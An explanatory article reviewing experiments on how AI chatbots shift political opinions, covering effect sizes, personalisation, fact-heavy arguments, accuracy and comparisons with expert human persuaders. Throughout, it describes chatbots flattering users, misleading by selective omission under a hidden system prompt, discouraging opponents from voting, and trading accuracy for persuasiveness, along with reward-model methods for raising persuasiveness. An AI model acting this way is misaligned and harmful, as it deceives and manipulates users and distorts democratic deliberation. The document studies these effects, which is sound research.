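# Generative AI's effects on belief formation, persuasion and democratic deliberation

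## How can generative AI affect what people believe?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. The most important kind for political opinion is the large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and writes replies. Most people use LLMs through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. By early 2026, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI for work and learning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Only some of their conversations touch on politics, but any conversation can lead a person to believe something new.

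An LLM is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Developers train it on text instead of writing rules for it. In the first and most general stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts which word fragment comes next, and after each poor prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right fragment more probable. The model learns grammar this way, along with many facts and many of the opinions, errors and rhetorical habits of the people who wrote the text. Post-training is everything that comes after this stage. Developers show the model examples of good replies, or collect ratings of its replies and adjust the weights to favour those that scored well. They can use this to make the model helpful, cautious about elections, or persuasive. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions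 that the operator places before every conversation. It does not change the weights, so a supermarket and a political party can run the same model under different instructions. Users usually do not see the system prompt. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these prompts, noted in April that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publish the system prompts of its chat products, but also found that the published version leaves out crucial portions.

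### Five routes to a belief

The most obvious way is for people to use generative AI to argue for a position. For example, a political party could instruct the chatbot on its website to persuade every visitor to support its housing plan, including a voter who asks about rents. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the experimental literature, lists policy appeals, campaign material, propaganda and interactive debate among the political uses of these models.

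A chatbot can also strengthen a belief by agreeing with it. For example, a woman who has quarrelled with her sister over money tells a chatbot her side and asks whether she was unreasonable. The chatbot says she wasn't, which makes her surer than before. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to agree with or validate its user more than the evidence warrants.

People also ask generative AI factual questions, such as which documents they need at the polling station or what a tax proposal would cost someone on their wage, and may act on the answers. If an answer is wrong or leaves something out, they have no particular reason to notice.

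Mass-produced AI content can affect people who never use a chatbot. For example, a reader who sees sixty angry comments under a local news story about a wind farm may conclude that the town opposes it, even if one person used an LLM to write fifty of them. Help with writing or discussion can affect the beliefs of the person who asks for it. A tenant who asks for a letter to the council about a cancelled bus may get a draft with a point about air quality that she hadn't considered, sign it, and a week later make the same point herself over dinner.

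The party's chatbot and the fake comments are deliberate attempts to influence people. Flattering replies, faulty answers and borrowed arguments can affect beliefs without anyone intending it, through everyday uses of chatbots such as asking questions and accepting drafts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. That judgement is about deliberate misuse and doesn't cover these unintended effects.

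### What counts as a changed mind

"Changing minds" can mean changing at least four things: beliefs, attitudes, voting intentions and behaviour. Experiments often measure only one of them. Take the proposal to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. A person might believe that the rise would cost jobs, which is either true or false. Their attitude is whether they are for or against the rise. Their voting intention might be to vote for a candidate who backs it, and their behaviour might be casting that vote or giving the candidate money.

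A change in a person's beliefs, attitudes, intentions or behaviour need not carry over to the others. A person can learn that a policy costs less than they thought and still dislike it. An advert can also shift an attitude without creating a new belief, by reminding the viewer of a consideration they already held. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) treats liking for a candidate as easier to change than the intention to vote for that candidate. On this view, an advert that works at all should change liking first. Most experiments on political persuasion by AI measure attitudes or intentions minutes after the conversation, so their results are only indirect evidence of how people vote.

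### How an experiment measures persuasion

Suppose a thousand people favour immigration more after talking to a chatbot about it. The chatbot may not have caused the change. Participants may have guessed what the researcher hoped to find, seen the news in between, or ticked a slightly different point on the scale the second time. Researchers can deal with all of these problems by randomly assigning each participant to talk to the chatbot (the treatment group) or do something irrelevant (the control group). With enough people, the two groups will be alike in age, party, stubbornness and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between them comes from the treatment or from chance.

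In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured AI persuasion in an experiment with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100. The treatment group then talked for two to ten turns with an LLM instructed to move them towards an assigned position, and everyone rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the treatment and control groups' average final ratings, with a shift towards the assigned position counted as positive. The initial ratings mainly make this estimate more precise, because they account for much of the variation in final ratings. They also let researchers separately examine people who initially opposed the position.

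Persuasion experiments commonly have two problems. The first is that people drop out. In the advertising experiments of Coppock and colleagues, an average of 42% of those who started the survey did not finish it. Dropout doesn't bias the comparison if the same sorts of people leave both groups, and the researchers found no evidence that the adverts had driven anyone away. But if a chatbot irritates people who disagree with it into quitting, those who remain will look persuaded even if none of them changed their minds. The second problem is that some people assigned to the treatment never receive it. If canvassers visit 1,000 people at home, perhaps 250 will open the door. If support among all 1,000 ends up 1 percentage point (pp) higher than in the control group, that 1 pp is the intention-to-treat effect, the average over everyone assigned to the treatment. The average effect on the 250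 who talked to a canvasser is four times as large, provided the visit did not affect the others.

Units cause even more confusion. In an invented experiment, ten people rate the statement "The city should charge cars for entering the centre".

| | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Average before | 48 | 48 |
| Answers afterwards | 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 30, 40, 60, 60, 85 |
| Average afterwards | 50 | 55 |
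| Share answering above 50 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The treatment group rose by 7 points, but the control group rose by 2 with no persuasion at all, so the persuasive effect is 55 − 50 = 5 pp. To express it in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread, take the control group's distances from its average: −30, −10, 0, 10 and 30. Their squares add up to 2,000. Dividing by five people gives 400, and the square root is 20. The effect is therefore 5/20 = 0.25 SD. (Statisticians who treat the five as a sample would divide by four and get an SD of 22.4. With thousands of respondents the difference disappears.)

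Now count supporters instead, meaning anyone above 50. The share goes from 40% to 60%, and the same ten answers yield an effect of 20 pp. For a yes-or-no outcome with share *p*, the SD is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), here √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49, so the effect comes to about 0.41 SD. Neither calculation is wrong. One measures how far people moved and the other how many crossed a line, and a small push can carry a lot of people across a line if they were standing next to it. (With ten people, of course, all of this could be luck.)

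Published studies measure persuasion on different scales. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked for agreement on a five-point scale, then counted any support as 1 and everything else as 0. Chatbots arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points over a control group that watched an unrelated video. That figure is not directly comparable with an effect on Hackenburg and colleagues' 0-to-100 scale.

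### What campaigns achieved before AI

Long before chatbots existed, political scientists tested whether leaflets, phone calls, doorstep visits and adverts persuade voters, and they mostly found very small effects. Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments, which test real campaigns on real voters, and added nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*. For contact within two months of a US general election, the pooled effect on candidate choice in the earlier studies was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from −0.29 to 0.55. The best estimate is therefore that contact persuaded about one voter in 800. The average effect in their own doorstep experiments was zero.

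Their explanation is that by the last weeks voters have already heard what they want to remember, and most of them choose by party. The rest of the data fits this reasonably well. In ballot measures, which carry no party labels, the pooled effect was 3.23 percentage points (1.44 to 5.03). In primaries, the effect was 4.5 points, though the interval included zero. Contact made long before a general election seemed to work when researchers measured the effect immediately, but it had disappeared when they measured again.

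Survey experiments, in which people watch an advert and answer questions straight away, give somewhat larger estimates. Coppock and colleagues tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people, with a control group that watched a car insurance advert. On average, the campaign adverts changed how much people liked the targeted candidate by 0.049 on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to about 1.2 points out of 100. They changed vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The effects were similarly small among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

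*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on the complete archive of 146 experiments that Democratic and left-leaning campaigns had commissioned from one testing company, so campaigns could not leave out adverts that failed. The archive covers 617 adverts and over 500,000 respondents. The average advert moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races below presidential level, 1.2 in the equivalent 2020 races and 0.8 in the 2020 presidential race. The researchers expect much smaller effects outside the survey, but note that a shift of a fraction of a point across millions of viewers can decide a close election.

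Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. They found no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or liking for Donald Trump, and could rule out an effect on liking for Trump above 0.024 SD. However, most presidential adverts went to the party's own supporters, and more were aimed at fundraising than at persuasion. The study is therefore good evidence about online advertising as campaigns used it, but weaker evidence about what a determined persuader could do.

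In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the first large chatbot studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the realistic effect of political advertising at under one percentage point of vote choice. They compared this with shifts of two to three points from chatbot conversations about the 2024 US presidential candidates, and concluded that AI persuasion works on a different scale. They may be right, but the comparison is rough because the chatbot figures are points of preference on a 0-to-100 scale, while the advertising figure counts votes. The setting in which persuasion is measured matters at least as much as the unit. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for the tuition policy by 13.5 pp, but this doesn't imply that such videos swing presidential elections by 13 points. To learn whether AI adds anything, researchers have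 to randomly assign people from the same sample to the human message or the chatbot, and ask both groups the same question at the same time.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

The size of an effect does not determine whether anyone should object to it. In experiments, persuasion broadly means any change of opinion caused by communication, such as when a doctor talks a patient out of smoking. Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false. Manipulation means influencing someone by bypassing or exploiting their judgement instead of giving reasons. Deception and manipulation often occur together, but a companion chatbot that plays on a lonely user's fear of losing it manipulates without stating anything false. If a model invents a statistic by accident, it misleads its user even though nobody meant to deceive them.

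A chatbot can mislead people without lying. Suppose a town is to vote on a bypass, and a resident asks a chatbot operated by a construction company what happened when the neighbouring town built one. The chatbot replies that traffic on the high street fell by 30% in the first year, that three new shops opened there and that the national government paid 60% of the cost. All of this is true, but the chatbot omits that traffic returned to its old level within five years, that eleven shops closed and that the neighbouring town's share of the cost used up its budget for school repairs. The company has told the chatbot, in the system prompt, to leave such things out.

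Every claim in the reply would pass a fact-check, but the resident would still believe, falsely, that the bypass cured the congestion and revived the high street. If the company intended this, it deceived her. Whether it also manipulated her is more debatable, but the tactic does exploit her judgement, because it depends on her trust. She put a question to something that presented itself as a neutral assistant, and she reasonably took the answer to be balanced. If the same three facts had come in a leaflet with the company's name on it, the company could fairly say that it gave her reasons and left her judgement intact, because people know what a leaflet is for and discount it. Some researchers use the term "stealth persuasion" for a chatbot steering its user without disclosing that it is trying to.

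The case also shows a limit of fact-checking as a safeguard. Hackenburg and colleagues had 466,769 claims by LLMs checked for accuracy to find out how often persuasive models get facts wrong. But to catch the bypass chatbot, a checker would need to know what it had left out.

### Beliefs and democracy

Elections distribute power according to what voters believe about how the economy did under the incumbent, what the challenger would do and whether officials counted the votes honestly. If enough of those beliefs are false, voters can remove a competent government or keep a bad one, even if each of them chooses sensibly given what they believe. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to a handbook on the subject, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write that democratic discussion depends on a shared information environment, which false content, biased systems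 and personalised feeds can weaken. Theories of deliberation also require citizens to exchange reasons before they decide. The case for voting based on the jury theorem, a mathematical result about majority votes, depends partly on citizens judging independently.

Epistemic health is how well a society forms true beliefs, corrects errors and keeps disagreement informed. Parts of it can be observed. Surveys can test whether people know what a law does or who voted for it. Researchers can track whether belief in a false claim falls after a correction and stays down. They can ask opponents of a policy for the best reason in its favour, and check whether people accept genuine recordings as readily as they reject forged ones. They can also count the distinct arguments in a debate. These measures don't necessarily improve together. A chatbot that answered everyone's factual questions correctly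 would raise survey scores, but if it also gave everyone the same three arguments, it would narrow the debate.

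## How far can a conversation with an AI shift political opinions, and why?

Two papers from December 2025 contain the most detailed evidence on this question. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates ahead of real elections. Hackenburg and colleagues had chatbots argue about hundreds of British policy questions, and varied the models, their instructions and their training to find out what made them persuasive. The teams share members, including David Rand, a senior author of both papers, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

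### Arguing for a candidate

Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump), named a topic that mattered to them and exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot. Lin and colleagues randomised whether the chatbot argued for Harris or for Trump, and whether it discussed policy or character. In the system prompt, they instructed it to be respectful and fact-based, acknowledge the participant's views first, and use the participant's stated preferences. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study.

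After the conversations, people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris one (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7). Everyone in this experiment talked to a chatbot, so the 2.9 points are the gap between two groups pushed in opposite directions. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.4 points. That is close to the effect of the adverts that Coppock and colleagues tested against a neutral control, which changed liking for a candidate by about 1.2 points out of 100.

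In the published reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the manuscript behind the paper, one referee worried that such a shift might consist of firm partisans going from 100 to 98. But voting intentions also moved. The share intending to vote for Harris was 3.1 pp higher after the pro-Harris conversation than after the pro-Trump one, and the share intending to vote for Trump was 2.2 pp lower. Halving these figures gives 1.5 and 1.1 pp per chatbot, compared with 0.7 pp for the adverts. The "different scale" that Vargiu and Nai saw may therefore amount to roughly double the effect of an advert in a US presidential race.

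Conversations about policy shifted opinions more than conversations about the candidates' personal qualities. The gap between the two chatbots was about 3.8 points for policy and 1.9 for personal qualities.

The chatbots also had instructions to encourage their own side's supporters to vote and to give the other side's supporters reasons to stay at home, for example that a single vote makes no difference. The encouragement raised the stated likelihood of voting by 2.4 points among Harris supporters and 2.6 points among Trump supporters, with larger gains among people who were not already certain to vote. The discouragement had no detectable effect.

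Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment around the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland and found much larger effects. The table's figures for these two countries are for chatbots that could use facts and tailor their arguments.

| Election | Participants in the whole experiment | Gap in preference between the two chatbots (0–100 scale) | Gap in intended votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Harris 3.1 pp, Trump 2.2 pp |
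| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | Mark Carney 8.4 pp, Pierre Poilievre 9.8 pp |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | Rafał Trzaskowski 9.5 pp, Karol Nawrocki 6.3 pp |

Even when halved, the effect of a single conversation in Canada or Poland was about five points. In Canada, models from three families (GPT, DeepSeek and Llama) were about equally persuasive, so the effect was not specific to one product.

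The largest shifts came in a study of about 500 people in Massachusetts, where voters were to decide in 2024 whether to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. Among the 99 strong opponents, a chatbot arguing for legalisation raised support by 14.8 points relative to a control group, though the interval was wide (6.0 to 23.7). A chatbot arguing against it lowered support among strong supporters by 5.6 points. People with views in between heard one case or the other, and the two groups ended up 22.7 points apart. Their views on legalising drugs in general also diverged by 8.9 points, but their views on cannabis hardly changed.

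The obvious explanation for the Massachusetts result is that few people had settled opinions on psychedelics, and the ballot paper did not show which side their party took. Kalla and Broockman found the same pattern in campaigns without AI, which moved voters on ballot measures but barely at all in general elections. Americans had also had nine years to make up their minds about Trump. It is harder to explain why Canada and Poland differed so much from the US, because the researchers also changed the models and some of the instructions. In exploratory analyses, Canadians who trusted AI more changed their views more, and older Poles changed theirs less.

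### What is left after a month

Vargiu and Nai estimate that about a third of the US effect remained after a month. In one analysis, Lin and colleagues estimated the lasting effect at 0.82 points (0.44 to 1.38) by multiplying the chatbot's immediate effect by the strength of the link between people's immediate and later preferences. When they assumed that everyone who skipped the follow-up had returned to their old view, the estimate was still 0.72 points.

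A direct comparison of the two groups a month later gives a less clear result. The pro-Harris conversation still raised the share intending to vote for Harris by 3.0 pp, but the interval ran from 0.4 to 5.5. The share intending to vote for Trump differed by 0.04 pp, with an interval of about 2.6 pp either side. The US effect was small to begin with, and a month later it was barely large enough for a sample of this size to detect.

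Hackenburg and colleagues found larger immediate effects, of about nine points after a conversation with GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. When they contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained, which is three points or more. The participants had mostly discussed policy questions on which nobody was campaigning. In an election, the other side would have had a month to reply, and Kalla and Broockman found that the effects of early campaign contact had vanished when measured again.

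### The levers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 models and 707 political issues. The abstract of the journal version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, gives the sample as 76,977 participants. According to the methods section, only 42,357 different people took part, and the larger number counts people once for each study they joined. This does not bias the comparisons, since the researchers randomised within each study. Few people dropped out (between 1.7% and 3.5%), and the main results did not change when the researchers filled in missing answers with people's original opinions.

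The table shows how much each change to the chatbot added to its persuasive effect.

| Change | Effect without it | Added by it | Randomised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text | 6.1 pp (GPT-4o), 6.9 pp (GPT-4.5) | 2.9 pp, 3.6 pp | Yes |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 10.6 pp | 1.6 pp | Only in part |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 pp | 2.3 pp | Yes |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 pp | 0.6 pp | Yes |
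| Training on successful conversations | 7.3 pp | 0.3 pp (could be chance) | Yes |
| Instruction to use information | 8.3 pp | 2.3 pp | Yes |
| Personal data about the user | 8.5 pp | 0.4 pp | Yes |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word text it wrote, and that the difference was 52% for GPT-4.5. (For GPT-4o, their own figures of 2.94 and 6.1 would give 48%.) But the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while reading 200 words takes about one, so people who talked to the model spent longer on the subject and saw more arguments. The experiment shows that a conversation persuades more than a short text, but not that the back-and-forth itself is the reason. In two smaller studies of controversial American issues, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive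 messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

**Model scale.** Researchers measure a model's scale by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in the first stage of training. Across 17 models, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 1.59 pp (1.07 to 2.13) larger shift in opinion. The relationship is logarithmic, so a hundredfold increase would add about twice as much, 3.19 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to models, so the estimate of each model's effect is causal. But they could not randomise model size, and large models may differ from small ones in other ways, such as the quality of their training text. To reduce such differences, they gave a set of open models identical post-training, and still found a gain of 1.83 pp per tenfold increase.

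Among commercial models, larger ones were not consistently more persuasive. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 percentage points (pp), more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), both of which are thought to be several times larger. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size as the newer one, shifted them by only 8.6 pp. In a direct comparison, the newer version was 3.5 pp more persuasive. OpenAI had changed the post-training, though as far as anyone outside the company knows, it was not trying to make the model better at politics. That update increased persuasion more than a hundredfold increase in compute would be expected to.

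A reward model scores another model's output. To build theirs, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations from the first study, using participants' opinions before and after each one. They trained it to read a conversation up to some point and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be.

The researchers then used the reward model in new conversations. If a user objects that rent controls would stop developers from building, for example, the chatbot drafts 12 replies (20 in the third study). It might cite a city where building continued in one draft, concede the point and change the subject in another, and ask about the user's own rent in a third. The reward model scores every draft, and the system sends only the highest-scoring one. It repeats this at each turn. This method doesn't change the chatbot's weights, so it also works on commercial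 models whose weights are secret.

The gain from choosing the best draft depends on how much the drafts differ. If their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. When the drafts are similar, the standard deviation is small, so the best one scores only slightly above the mean. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is why the method added 2.32 pp for two open models from Meta but only 0.63 pp for commercial models, whose replies tend to be more consistent.

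For the smaller of the two open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Hackenburg and colleagues report a rise from about 6 pp to 9 pp. That made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models would not stop someone from making a small open model this persuasive. The main expense is collecting tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions are measured before and after.

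The team also tried supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method in which a model learns to imitate examples. Training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added 0.26 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Each chatbot received one of eight sets of instructions. The basic one said only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told the model to tell stories, to point out how many people agreed, to link the policy to the user's own moral values (moral reframing), or to draw out the user's views at length before arguing (deep canvassing). The most effective instruction, to present plenty of facts and evidence, had an effect of 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, which political scientists had earlier tested in conversations between people, did worse than the basic instruction. They may depend on people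 believing that someone is really listening to them.

### Does it help to know the user?

Much of the early worry about AI persuasion was about personalisation, or tailoring a message to what is known about its recipient. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica made the idea notorious with its claims about the 2016 Brexit referendum and US election, and LLMs could now write a separate message for every voter at almost no cost.

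Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalization in three ways. They put the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the prompt, fine-tuned models on conversations that included personal data, and gave such data to the reward model. The data covered age, gender, education, party, ideology and a few other traits. Pooled, these methods added 0.43 percentage points (0.22 to 0.64) to the shift in opinion, and none added more than 1 point. The benefit is real but so small that detecting it would take a very large sample, which most earlier experiments did not have.

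This explains much of why the earlier results conflict. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for customised messages. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Hackenburg and Margetts on microtargeting with LLMs, among work that found limited, context-dependent or no evidence of a benefit. By contrast, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had participants argue with either another person or GPT-4, and in some conditions gave the opponent personal information about the participant. They reported that GPT-4 strongly outperformed when it had this information, compared with GPT-4 without it.

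Salvi and colleagues withdrew that claim in an *Author Correction* (September 2026), explaining that they had made a calculation error. The P value for the comparison (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance if personalisation did nothing) was 0.07, not 0.04, and so above the customary threshold of 0.05. GPT-4 with personal information still beat human opponents, but the experiment no longer showed that the information was the reason.

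The change in p-value from 0.04 to 0.07 is small, and the result was never strong. In the corrected estimate, personalisation raised the odds of greater agreement by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%, which is compatible with no benefit, a slight one, or more than a doubling of the odds. The Polish experiment by Lin and colleagues is also imprecise. Withholding personal information from the chatbot reduced the gap in preference by 1.6 points, but the interval ran from a reduction of 6.0 to an increase of 2.9. Neither result contradicts a benefit of half a point, and Hackenburg and colleagues have by far the most precise estimate.

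Tailoring adds little because it helps only if different people respond to different arguments, and on most issues the same arguments seem to work on nearly everyone. A chatbot without a profile can also learn about the user during the conversation. A user who writes that she is worried about her son's school, for example, gives it a concern to address. A chatbot that has talked to someone daily for a year and remembers what they said would have much more to go on than nine survey answers, but none of these experiments tested one.

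### Why facts persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues think that most of the methods that make AI more persuasive work through information density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to count these claims, and its counts correlated well with those of two professional fact-checkers (0.87). Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, about 0.30 percentage points per extra claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across all conditions, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75% among commercial models.

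In these experiments, facts persuaded people more than appeals to values did. Some political psychologists would have expected the opposite, because theories of politically motivated reasoning hold that people reject facts that threaten their side, so a persuader should appeal to identity and values.

But the evidence linking the number of claims to persuasion is partly correlational. The researchers randomised the instructions, so the instruction to use information did cause both more claims and more persuasion. They did not randomise the number of claims separately, though, and the instruction may also have made the chatbot sound more confident or more expert. The correlation of 0.77 is also imprecise, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, because it is based on only eight instructions.

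The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models' responses. At 0.30 percentage points per claim, that should have raised persuasion by about 0.35 percentage points, but it rose by 2.32. Most of the gain must have come from something other than the number of claims, perhaps better-chosen facts or a better fit with what the user had just said.

Lin and colleagues studied the same question in their US experiment by coding the chatbots' use of 27 rhetorical strategies. Supplying facts was one of the strongest predictors of success. This was only a correlation, but the Canadian and Polish studies randomised the strategies. Telling some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence cut the gap in preference from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

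That is the best evidence that facts account for much of the persuasive effect, although here too the instruction changed more than the use of facts. The chatbots without facts also did less to anticipate objections and to make participants think the question through, both of which are hard to do without mentioning any evidence.

Facts from a chatbot should also be more persuasive if people think it is impartial. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 experiment, ChatGPT tried to correct people's economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. It is therefore uncertain whether voters would be as receptive to a chatbot that carried a party's branding.

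### More claims, more errors

A persuader that relies on facts needs a supply of them, and the supply of good ones runs out. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. (On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers.) Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. But the things that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less reliable:

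- The instruction to use information lowered the accurate share from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 70% to 56% for GPT-4.5 in the second study.
- The reward model lowered it by 2.2 pp in the open models.
- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, so much more persuasive than the August 2024 one, made 12.5 pp fewer accurate claims.

In round figures, GPT-4o makes 25 claims per conversation with the instruction, 62% of them accurate, and 10 without it, 78% of them accurate. That is about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones with the instruction, compared with about 8 and 2 without it. Users of the fact-heavy chatbot therefore get about twice as many accurate claims, but more than four times as many inaccurate ones.

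The evidence suggests that the falsehoods are not what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information. Its share of inaccurate claims was 2.5 pp higher than under the ordinary information instruction, and it was if anything less persuasive (by 0.73 pp, which could be chance). Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," Rand told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The errors look like a by-product of demanding many claims from a model that doesn't have enough sound ones. The test was mild, however, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims so little, and a well-chosen lie might persuade more than a randomly invented one.

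If errors are a by-product, the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy is not inevitable. Fine-tuning on successful conversations made the open models 4.9 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. In Canada, the chatbots that could use facts were more persuasive than those that could not, and scored 4.7 points higher on a 100-point accuracy scale. A campaign that checked its chatbot's claims before sending them might lose very little persuasiveness. As Rand points out in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the chatbot could still mislead by omission, like the one in the bypass example.

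To see what a determined persuader could achieve, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which combinations of AI model, instruction, training and personal data would work best, then examined the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. These shifted opinions by an average of 15.9 percentage points, against 9.4 for all conversations, and by 26.1 points among people who had started out opposed. The chatbots made an average of 22.5 claims in each of these conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, against 16% across all conversations. Each prediction came from a statistical model fitted to other data, which guards against selecting conversations that succeeded by chance. However, the sample is small, and the participants were paid and had agreed to discuss politics with a machine.

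### Why the right's chatbots made more errors

Lin and colleagues found that chatbots arguing for the right-wing candidate were less accurate in all three countries. They had a search-based model from Perplexity rate the accuracy of each message from 0 to 100. In the US, the pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points below the pro-Harris one. The gaps were much smaller in Canada, where the pro-Poilievre chatbot scored 4.7 points below the pro-Carney one, and in Poland, where the pro-Nawrocki chatbot scored 6.3 points below the pro-Trzaskowski one. To test whether the US result was peculiar to their system, the researchers had 12 other models write opening replies to 400 of the American participants. All 12 were less accurate when arguing for Trump.

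To check the rater for bias, Lin and colleagues tested it on 207 news articles that professional fact-checkers had already judged. Its ratings agreed with the professionals' average (0.79) better than the professionals agreed with one another (0.62). They also showed 80 of its verdicts on the chatbots' statements to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, and the average response to every verdict was agreement. These checks make crude partisanship unlikely, but the Democrats and Republicans saw each verdict before saying whether they agreed, which is an easier test to pass than a blind one.

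The scores also may not measure factual accuracy alone. Lin and colleagues published examples that include a paragraph praising Harris's transparency and one praising Trump's integrity. Both scored 0 out of 100, largely because the rater considered them one-sided. Before publication, a referee had asked whether such praise is a factual claim at all. A low score can mean false statements, a slanted selection of true ones, or opinions that conflict with the rater's sources, so the 22.5 points should not be read as a difference in the share of false statements.

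Vargiu and Nai attribute the gap to imbalances in what the models "know". That may be right, because a model trained on fewer sound arguments for a candidate will have to improvise more. The gap narrowed as the US conversations went on, mainly because the pro-Trump chatbot became more accurate after its first message. There was no gap in Massachusetts, where the chatbots for and against psychedelics were about equally accurate, with a median score of 90, so arguing a side does not by itself produce the errors. The experiments cannot separate the influence of the training text from that of a candidate's own statements, which a chatbot supporting that candidate has to defend whether or not they are true.

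## Does AI persuade better than skilled people, and can it move people to act?

Campaigns already employ professional persuaders, so a chatbot that shifts opinions by several points matters most if it can outperform them. Early studies, such as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, compared AI with ordinary participants rather than skilled persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, recruited champion debaters and professional canvassers, and found that the AI was still more persuasive.

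### The contest

The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with a total of 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about something non-political. The researchers instructed the AI persuaders to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in the team's earlier experiments.

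| Human persuaders | Number | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8 per conversation | Three-week tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
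| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour, prizes up to £1,000, about £8.50 per conversation | 8 hours of paid research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
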